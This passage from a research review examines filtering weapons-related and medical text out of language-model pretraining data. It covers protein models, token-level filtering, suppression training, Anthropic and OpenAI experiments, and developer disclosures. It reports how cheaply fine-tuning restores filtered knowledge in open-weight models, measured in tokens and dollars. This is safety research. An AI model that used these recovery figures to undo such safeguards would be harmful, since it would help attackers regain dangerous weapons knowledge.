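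The effect was uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for more than three quarters of the decline in the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids. In the mutation test, they were the only family with a clear decline. The average decline is therefore a poor guide to the effect on most individual families, including those that matter most for security. ESM-2, the design the team used, is also relatively poor at predicting viral proteins, so it had less ability to lose than a better model would.

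A narrow filter had much of the effect of a wide one. In the model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Filtering some virus families had little effect on the others. A developer could therefore target particular families without damaging research on the rest, but would have to decide in advance which ones are dangerous.

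When the researchers trained the models further on the removed sequences, average performance on hidden amino acids and mutations returned to the unfiltered level at every model size. The retrained models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones. Retraining cost more for larger models, though even the largest took less than $80 of computing. The researchers think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

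Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that filtered models may already contain some useful signals about the excluded material.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from the questions the two teams asked. O'Brien's team called a filter tamper-resistant if the filtered model still did worse than the unfiltered one after a fixed amount of further training, and compared it with methods that failed much sooner. The protein team asked how much effort it would take to recover all of the lost ability, which can be little even if a safeguard lasts ten times longer than the alternatives.

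*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also applies the cost measure to *Deep Ignorance* and estimates that one of its fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. The introduction treats this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, but O'Brien's models were still below the unfiltered baseline when those runs ended, so $50 would have reversed it only partly. Reversing it fully would have cost more, though probably not enough to deter a well-funded group that already had the data.

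The protein models were also given more data. Going by the published computing figures, the largest one needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens to recover fully at predicting hidden amino acids. O'Brien's team stopped at about 300 million tokens, with a model more than twice the size, and their filtered models might also have caught up if they had continued. But the largest protein model recovered at mutation prediction within 400 million tokens, so the amount of data can't explain the whole difference.

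The restored data also differed. The protein models got back all the viral proteins that the filter had removed, but not the close relatives that aren't viral. O'Brien's models got a selection of about 24,000 papers after a filter had deleted tens of millions of documents. Most of the deleted documents were probably harmless, but some would have explained the same biology in other words, as textbooks and lectures do. Experiments on invented biographies suggest that models need such variety before they can answer questions about a fact. A protein model needs it less because it is tested on the same kind of sequence that it trains on.

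The two kinds of model may also recover at different speeds because of what they learned from the data left after filtering. All proteins use the same amino acids and follow the same physical rules, so a model trained on other proteins has already learned much of what it needs for viral ones. Further training on measurements from harmless proteins alone recovered part of the lost skill with viral mutations. Harmless text didn't help O'Brien's models, but that text wasn't about biology, so the two results aren't closely comparable.

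*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* attributes the language models' resistance to tampering to the numerical form of their weights rather than to missing knowledge. If that is correct, the protein result may better indicate how long a filter's effect lasts, and *Deep Ignorance* would mainly show that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model until someone puts it back. Repeating both experiments with the same measure of recovery and with models of several sizes would help decide between these explanations.

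In practice, the missing protein data is easier to find than the missing text. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, sorted by species, so the protein team reasonably left data collection out of its estimate. Text about biological threats is scattered and takes expertise to select, so a text filter protects somewhat better until someone publishes a well-chosen collection. The protein team suggests controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Its results give some support to data controls, since the models learned viral families mostly from those families' own sequences. But such controls would work mainly for unpublished data, because copies of the existing databases are already on computers all over the world.

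## Removing single tokens instead of whole documents

A document-level filter can only keep or delete a whole document, and the one O'Brien and colleagues used probably deleted a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that hides only the unwanted tokens in a document.

The researchers tried to train models that know little medicine but still know biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge because the models they could afford to train were too small to show any dangerous ability, with or without a filter.

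An invented travel note shows the problem:

> The ferry to the island leaves at nine, and the walk to the beach takes half an hour. Bring sandals. Last year my brother cut his foot on a shell, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics for the infected wound. The café by the harbour sells the best lemonade on the coast.

Only six of the note's 51 words, "prescribed antibiotics for the infected wound", are about medicine. A document-level filter can either keep the note, in which case the model learns from those six words, or delete it, which also removes the other 45 from the training data.

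Many real pages mix medical text with other text. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, the more educational part of FineWeb, contained no medical tokens. In another 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40% contained some medical tokens, but usually too few for a document-level filter to act on. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

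A model can learn even from scattered fragments. In 2019, Radford and others at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which quoted a phrase or two of French, and the model learned some basic French.

### Masking and removal

In ordinary training, every token in a document adds to the loss, the penalty that the training program tries to lower. Masking gives each token a switch, m, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

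loss = −Σ m × log p(token | all the tokens before it)

The model is therefore not trained to predict "antibiotics" in the travel note. The word stays in the input, though, because the model needs the earlier text to predict "The café". This keeps the document coherent, but the model can learn something about medical words from using them as context.

Removal also switches off the loss and replaces each medical token with a placeholder. In the travel note, the model would read something like this:

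> Last year my brother cut his foot on a shell, and the doctor ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢. The café by the harbour sells the best lemonade on the coast.

Hiding words keeps them out of the model's training, but it leaves gaps in the text. A sentence that depends on a hidden word may no longer make sense.

### Labelling the tokens

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. A person or a language model can easily classify an article as medical or non-medical, but the word "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. The label also has to cover whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", the first two words are medical only because of the third.

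Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One language model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones, of which about 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly. Rathi and Radford then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, and repeated this until no more qualified.

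Running Gemma over a whole corpus would take too much computing, so the researchers used these labels to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. A simple formula converts their internal activity into a probability that the token is medical. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Running the classifier takes a small fraction of the computing needed for pretraining.

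The exams later used to test the models largely determined what counted as "medicine". The category includes virology, human physiology and medical genetics, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. A filter for weapons knowledge would need a similar list of topics, but its designers would have no existing exam syllabus to base it on.

### What the filter did

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from unrelated fields. To compare the filters, they varied the share of tokens each one removed from 3% to 50%, and trained a 521-million-parameter model each time. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with the token-level filter consistently had lower loss on biology papers.

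They express the size of the effect as an effective compute slowdown. This compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that is equally bad at predicting medical text:

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was a factor of about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. If training such a model takes a week, a smaller unfiltered model trained on the same machines could match the document-filtered one on medicine in less than six hours, and the token-filtered one in about a minute and a half.

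The number describes how little medicine the model has learned for the computing used to train it. The name is slightly misleading, because filtered training doesn't take 7,000 times as long, and restoring the medical knowledge doesn't take 7,000 times the computing.

The 7,000 figure is also less certain than the 30. Larger models in the series trained on proportionally more text, so the smallest should have used roughly 1/900 of the largest one's computing. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of that computing would be smaller than any in the series, which suggests that the estimate depends on extending the trend line beyond the data. Still, the slowdown grew steadily with model size for both filters, and filtering similarly had a bigger effect on larger protein models.

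Masking acts directly on a model's loss on text, so comparing filters by that loss favours masking. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on medical exam questions. Filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of questions from Indian and American exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on scores in other subjects.

The token-filtered models answered the public's common health questions correctly ten to twenty times less often than the unfiltered model when the questions were open-ended. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, filtered models discussed low temperatures. The answers were often fluent, so a user unfamiliar with the subject might not notice that they were nonsense.

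Filtering has to start early. Masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start, so a developer can't save money by filtering only the last part of the corpus.

### Noisy labels

Every classifier makes mistakes, and a model may learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. The best token classifier still disagreed with the Gemma-based labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and the team flips a share r of its decisions, the new error rate is

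error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If a classifier is 89% accurate, flipping one in ten of its decisions at random raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, although further increases mattered less once the rate was high.

A developer can partly compensate by setting a very low threshold for removing tokens, because larger models can still learn the harmless subjects from the tokens that remain. But the more aggressive filters also made the models worse in all areas, so this works best for a developer with spare computing power.

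Rough labels were less of a problem than random errors. When the team gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. They also trained strong classifiers on labels from a much weaker one. The token-level classifier became more accurate than the weak one, but the document-level classifier did not.

Random flips are an imperfect model of real mistakes. A real classifier might catch almost everything about infections but miss most of the text about poisons. That would leave one topic mostly intact instead of thinning out all of them, and the average error rate wouldn't show it.

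*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that depends less on complete labels. The developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets text labelled as being about it change only that part, and deletes the part after training. Unlabelled text on the subject also mostly changed the reserved part, presumably because the model had already begun to handle the subject there. In tests that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off than two document-level filters.

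### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

A chatbot should decline questions about a dangerous subject that was filtered out of its training data, instead of inventing an answer. Some researchers doubt that filtered models can learn to do this, because a model may need to be trained on harmful material to recognise it, and research on toxic text supports their doubt.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of selecting text. Removing documents that Perspective rated as toxic made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the models that were best at identifying toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61% of the corpus, also lowered average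 scores on general question-answering by 2.7%, though some of that loss may come from having less text.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard (2025) added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a constant amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, and varied 4chan's share from 0% to 25% across models. They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

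| Toxicity score, out of 100 | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on human-style preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment in the table. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts as well. More toxic examples, they think, give the model a more distinct representation of toxicity that developers can target. Strong steering still considerably damaged the 4chan model's handling of ordinary text, and more so than the clean model's. Weak steering did little damage to either.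 Raising the share of 4chan text in the training data above 10% made steering less effective again.

These results fit those of Maini's team, whose models became slightly more willing to help with harmful requests when trained only on safe pages.

Rathi and Radford got the opposite result for medical knowledge. They fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

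Both sets of findings can be true because the tasks differ. Toxic posts mostly consist of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model needs examples to learn to tell toxic uses from harmless ones. A medical question contains words that almost never appear in the training data after token removal, so a model trained on that data can refuse the question just by detecting unfamiliar words. The document-filtered model may have had difficulty because those words were still scattered through the documents that the filter kept, which would make it harder to separate questions to refuse from questions to answer.

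Another test supports this explanation. From the models' internal activity, the team could tell medical text from other text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but they had much more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease in the token-filtered models. Developers often need a model to distinguish between questions within a dual-use subject. A token-filtered model can decline the whole subject, but its developer would find it hard to make it answer questions about vaccine side effects and refuse questions about making a virus more infectious.

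A model that refuses unfamiliar words without recognising harm might also help with a dangerous request that uses only everyday language or comes with a document explaining the terms. The experiment didn't test either case.

### Training against the subject

Further training can restore a model's knowledge of a filtered subject. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, returning the loss on medical text to the level of an unfiltered model took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after the unlearning method published with WMDP. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as after unlearning.

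Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, tried to make this retraining harder in *DETER*. They first removed FineWeb-Edu's most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of its tokens. While pretraining the model on the rest, they added one step after every 50 that used some of the removed documents and adjusted the model's weights to make its predictions on them worse. These extra steps added only about 2% to the computing.

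They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Millions of fine-tuning tokens needed | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1.03B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filter (removal) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filter, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filter with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

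At 1 billion parameters, suppression raised the number of tokens more than 20-fold compared with document filtering alone. The model's loss on ordinary web text hardly changed. Its knowledge of biology declined somewhat more than with document filtering, but less than with token filtering.

Every method in the table failed within about 2 million tokens, which is perhaps a few hundred research papers, or 0.01% of the pretraining data. O'Brien's filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after about 300 million tokens, but the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien's models had to answer questions about the content.

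Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions, where the advantage was smaller. They continued fine-tuning the two largest models well after those models had matched the unfiltered model on papers. By the end, suppression still did better than document filtering but no better than token filtering. They haven't yet tried combining suppression with token filtering.

Suppression also made the smallest model harder to retrain when its corpus was unfiltered and it had trained on the medical documents in the normal way. This gives some support to the argument that slow retraining is weak evidence of missing knowledge, since a training method can slow retraining even when the corpus covers the subject.

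Classifier mistakes do more harm here than in ordinary filtering. A harmless document that the filter deletes by mistake is merely lost, but if it is also used as a suppression example, the program trains the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used only documents that scored above a high threshold for suppression. On their test set, 94% of the documents above the threshold were medical, but about half of all medical documents fell below it.

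### From medicine to weapons

Medicine is a reasonable subject for these experiments because it involves a lot of factual knowledge, has established exams, and borders on biology, so researchers can see whether a filter damages a neighbouring field. The comparison between token and document filtering probably carries over to other subjects, because harmless pages will also contain stray sentences about them.

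The size of the effect is much harder to transfer from medicine to biological weapons. Medicine makes up a large part of FineWeb-Edu and has a distinctive vocabulary. Text that would help someone build a biological weapon is rare and uses much the same words as ordinary microbiology. A classifier for it would make more mistakes, and mistakes quickly weakened the filter in the experiments with flipped labels. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and O'Brien's team have filtered text related to real weapons, but they removed whole documents. Nobody appears to have published a test of token filtering on such text.

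Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies tokens about medicine, which aren't always the tokens that improve a model's medical ability. Similarly, a page on troubleshooting laboratory equipment might help a model learn a dangerous skill without mentioning a pathogen.

A filter that achieves the same 7,000-fold slowdown could still leave a frontier model with some knowledge of the unwanted subject. If the model were trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it would perform on that subject like an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10²² operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is more than 60% of what O'Brien's team used to train its unfiltered model, which did learn some of the biology in WMDP.

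The slowdown might be far greater than 7,000-fold at that size if it kept growing as it did in the small models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could instead reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

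Labelling may also get harder. The models that labelled medical text for these experiments were far more capable than the ones being trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its corpus. It can use its previous model, which may be good enough to recognise known weapons science but could miss text whose importance only a more capable model would see.

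## Weapons-information filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2025, the month *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each published results on removing weapons-related text from their pretraining data. Researchers at Anthropic found a modest benefit, while OpenAI found almost none when it compared two of its models. An Anthropic employee later said the company considered filtering unsuited to preventing chemical and biological misuse. By late 2026, most large developers said little about whether they filtered such text.

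### Choosing a filter at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic set out to remove text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They gave every document a harm score and deleted those above a threshold. They count six ways of producing the score, which come down to five kinds:

| Method | How it scores a document | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
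| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks the document against written rules on CBRN content | High |
| Holdout loss | Two models predict the document, one of them specialised in CBRN text | High |
| FastText | A very simple model looks at single words and pairs of words | Low |
| Name matching | Software counts how densely names from a list of CBRN terms occur | Lowest |

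Holdout loss uses the same penalty as ordinary training. A model that has seen a lot of weapons text predicts more of it unusually well, so the score is in effect

score = loss of the ordinary model − loss of the specialised model

The two losses should be about equal on a cake recipe. The specialised model should have a clearly lower loss on a document about chemical weapons, so that document gets a high score.

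The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score on this set, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

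Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier instead. They tried it alone, with the list of names to flag more documents, and with the prompted classifier as a second stage. They then trained models on the filtered data.

The second stage made the filter ineffective, and models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the model-written answers in their test set. They also think harm in this field is hard to define in a prompt and easier for a classifier to learn from examples.

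The rules may also have been too lenient for this purpose. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed only the documents that the first classifier had flagged, it could restore some of them but not remove any others. WMDP's questions mostly cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, and a page on those can improve a model's score without breaking a rule about weapons. That would explain why the two-stage filter didn't lower the score, and the slight rise could be chance.

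Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement either, so the team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. They read samples of the text it flagged and found the kind of CBRN information they wanted to remove. But they don't report what share of the corpus the filter deleted, so outsiders can't compare it with the 8% to 9% of documents that the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed.

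### What a reduction of a third means

To measure the effect, the team trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of documents. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the team compared how far each model was above that:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

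Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced the model's margin over guessing by 33%. This is a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy.

Another way to read the result is to suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest:

accuracy = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

On this assumption, the unfiltered model could answer about 116 questions in 1,000 without guessing, and the filtered one about 77. The filter cut that number by a third, but it was low to begin with. O'Brien's unfiltered model, which was weak for its size, scored 53% on the biology part of the same test. Chen's team describe their models only as medium-sized, and their result doesn't show how the filter would affect a model that can answer most of the questions.

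The fall is unlikely to be noise. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and if the two errors are independent, the true reduction is probably about 28% to 39%. The share of knowledge removed could be higher, because some of the 8.7 points may come from spotting likely answers by their wording, which a filter doesn't affect.

The filtering might reduce the help an attacker gets by much more or much less than a third. Someone following a long plan needs every step to work, so a model missing a few crucial facts might be useless to them. If they can look those facts up, the loss might hardly matter. The team didn't test whether the filtered model could recover the knowledge through fine-tuning or use text supplied in a prompt, and left both questions for later work.

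The team found no significant loss on harmless subjects at the chosen threshold. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code was unaffected, while the mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. Chemistry and biology declined first when the filter became too aggressive. The team reports all these results relative to the unfiltered model. That model's WMDP score makes it plausible that it was also close to guessing on the chemistry and biology questions. If so, it had little knowledge of those subjects to lose.

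### Why Anthropic preferred other safeguards

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company hadn't adopted filters for information about chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering is appealing because nobody can trick a model into sharing knowledge it doesn't have, and a thief who steals the weights doesn't gain that knowledge either.

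Anthropic found, though, that removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the filters, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry text that the models would become much less useful to scientists. The company wasn't sure reducing the risk would be worth that.

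Wei gave no figures and didn't say whether this referred to Chen's experiment, but the two accounts are compatible. A loss of 2.9 points is a third of the margin over guessing, but a small change for a company deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research. A model with a search tool can find a paper that was missing from its training data. Anthropic also tried filtering that kind of data but didn't get enough assurance from it. The company relies instead on input and output classifiers, which it can update quickly when someone finds a new way around them.

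Wei did not rule out filtering material on subjects with few legitimate uses, or papers on how developers keep AI systems under control. Chen and colleagues had similarly proposed in their post that developers remove research describing how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers.

### The replies

One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before giving up on filtering. Wei hadn't said whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages, how much knowledge of related science the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, or whether the tests involved practical tasks or only textbook questions. Wei also hadn't made clear whether Anthropic had run the broad version at scale or extrapolated from a smaller experiment.

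The researcher also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing them with extra general biology text had made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge. If Anthropic had not done the same, its broad filters would appear to remove more harmless knowledge than they need to.

Another reader extended the argument about search tools. Even with a perfect filter, the model can still search the web, so the developer has to monitor what it looks up and how it uses what it finds. The reader argued that monitoring good enough to do this would also catch misuse of knowledge stored in the weights, so the filter would add nothing.

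This is a strong objection where the developer runs the model and the monitoring works. But classifiers sometimes miss things, and a filtered model can reveal less when they do. Monitoring also ends when someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Wei's reasoning therefore applies less well to open models, as the *Deep Ignorance* researcher pointed out.

Someone else in the discussion claimed that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, to keep it below the level at which the company requires stricter safeguards. Anthropic's report on its filtering experiment doesn't support this. Chen and colleagues describe models trained for comparison and never mention Opus 4. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Anthropic announced that it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 would significantly help people with a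 basic scientific background to obtain or make such weapons, so it switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution. If Anthropic did filter the data, it didn't remove enough to rule out that risk.

### One model for the public, another for specialists

Much of Wei's argument is about harm to science, and the *Deep Ignorance* researcher proposed a way to avoid most of that harm. A developer would pretrain a model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. It would release the general version to the public. It would train the other further on the removed text and offer it only to registered users such as biologists.

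The proposal assumes that few people need the sensitive material. The researcher guessed that a filtered model might serve users up to about the first year of a doctorate, or more than 99% of them. The proposal also depends on a filtered model being able to learn the missing subject if someone supplies enough text, which is a drawback of filtering in open models.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run yields a single model with fixed abilities. With the company AE Studio, Anthropic developed a more flexible alternative named GRAM. Like the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, GRAM confines a sensitive subject to a removable part of the network, but it has a separate part, called a module, for each of several subjects. The developer can later delete each module or keep it for trusted users, so four modules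 give 16 possible versions of one model.

In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and was about as hard to reverse with a small amount of further training. The gap between having a module and not having it was wider in larger models.

The researchers measured these effects by how well the models predicted text, so they don't know whether removing a module would stop a model from helping with a real task. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. Like filtering, GRAM can't separate a dangerous skill from general knowledge if the two depend on the same facts.

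GRAM could also suit open-weight models, since a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentions this line of research as a possible way to make them safer.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI had a more pressing reason to filter, because it was about to release the weights of its gpt-oss models. The two models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, came out in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The card's passage on filtering doesn't explain how those filters work or how much text they removed.

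A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To see whether this mattered, the team compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI hadn't halved the biology data for o4-mini, so the team expected o4-mini to do better in biology once neither model was refusing questions.

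Despite the filtering, the gpt-oss model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They add that this might be mildly reassuring, since an attacker who put the filtered-out biology back might not gain much.

The comparison is weaker evidence against filtering than that conclusion suggests. The two models differed in more than their biology data, so this wasn't a controlled experiment like Chen's. The paper also doesn't say whether o4-mini's data had gone through the same CBRN filters. If it had, the comparison tested only the halving, not the filters.

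Halving a dataset is also a mild intervention, with less than a quarter of the effect of removing 95% of the text, according to the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references. The trillions of tokens used to train a large model will also contain the same biology in many other places.

O'Brien found OpenAI's result hard to reconcile with the positive results from Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team removed. O'Brien's team deleted nearly every document that touched on the subject, Anthropic's filter targeted harmful CBRN content, and OpenAI reduced some biology datasets in addition to using a filter it didn't describe. The models also differed greatly in size, so the comparison can't show how much of a subject a filter has to remove from a frontier model.

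OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss didn't depend on the filter. The company trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and estimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. The resulting model stayed below the company's "High" level, at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues also found that on most of their biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss.

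Their paper gives some support to Wei's argument about search tools. OpenAI had earlier shown that access to a web browser substantially improves models' results on tests of biological risk.

The measures don't seem to have made gpt-oss much worse at medicine. OpenAI reports that the larger model nearly matched o3, its best closed reasoning model at the time, on HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations. Without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare, nobody can tell whether it would have done better without the measures.

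### What developers disclosed by late 2026

The two sentences on gpt-oss are more than most developers publish about weapons text. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for a June 2026 model, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The most detailed account for GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a template for the European Union's AI Act. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American company Reflection.

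| Model | What the developer says it filtered | Weapons text named |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Harmful content, with CBRN filters reused from GPT-4o | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Duplicates, low-quality text, pornographic, violent and abusive content | No |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Duplicates, and whatever "classification" covers | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Personal information, illegal content, piracy sites, and text failing checks for "quality and safety" | No |
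| Beam, November 2026 | Duplicates, personal data, sexual content | No |

A developer that doesn't mention a filter may still use one. OpenAI had working CBRN filters in 2025 and could have applied them to Astra under the heading of safety. Anthropic's "classification" could refer to a CBRN classifier like the one Chen's team built, or only to one that scores how well a page reads. Beam is the clearest case of a model trained without a CBRN filter, because Reflection writes that filters for individual harms are still to come.

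The European template has developers describe what they do to remove illegal content. OpenAI says its measures may include keyword rules, classifiers and matching files against known illegal ones. Because publishing a virology paper is legal, a developer can answer fully without mentioning biology. Answers also tend to be general. AIAL's *Gemma 4*, an outside assessment of Google's summary for one of its open models, gave the summary a C, mainly because it offered high-level information where the template calls for detail.

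A researcher interviewed in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said that companies hide the details of pretraining from competitors and worry about copyright claims. Neither reason fully explains the silence on weapons filters. A company could publish the share of documents a filter removed and the change in test scores, as O'Brien's team did, without revealing which books or websites were in the corpus.

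The Chinese company Moonshot came closer to this in October 2026, though for hacking, not weapons. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news article based on Reuters, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the safety measures.

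Moonshot had removed the data from both the pretraining corpus and later trial-and-error training, so the figures don't show the effect of the pretraining filter alone. The model trained without the data was still better at these tasks than its predecessor. The company says it wants to avoid open releases that advance what models can do in cyberattacks, which is a less demanding goal than making the model incapable of them.

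Reflection used a similar standard for Beam. It asked whether the release would add to the risk from comparable open models, and concluded that it wouldn't add materially. OpenAI also gave weight to this comparison for gpt-oss. The comparison is reasonable for any single release, since withholding one model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. But it gives developers little reason to be the first to filter. The risk can also rise considerably over a series of releases that each pass the test, if each new model may be slightly more capable than the last.

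### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic. He now stresses that filtering alone can't protect an open model against fine-tuning or text supplied in a prompt. He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when it is only the simplest one, and that open-weight developers have barely begun to use it.

O'Brien also withdrew the paper's argument that a search tool adds little danger because a person could use it without the model. He attributes that argument to thinking too much about the chatbots of 2025. By late 2026 he was running Claude agents continuously to automate his experiments, and they helped him a great deal even though he can write code himself. An agent that finds, reads and applies papers could likewise help someone who has access to the same papers. He wants developers to invest in methods that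 stop a model from learning a dangerous subject later or reasoning about it from text it is given, and says this will require new science as well as scaling up known techniques.

### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

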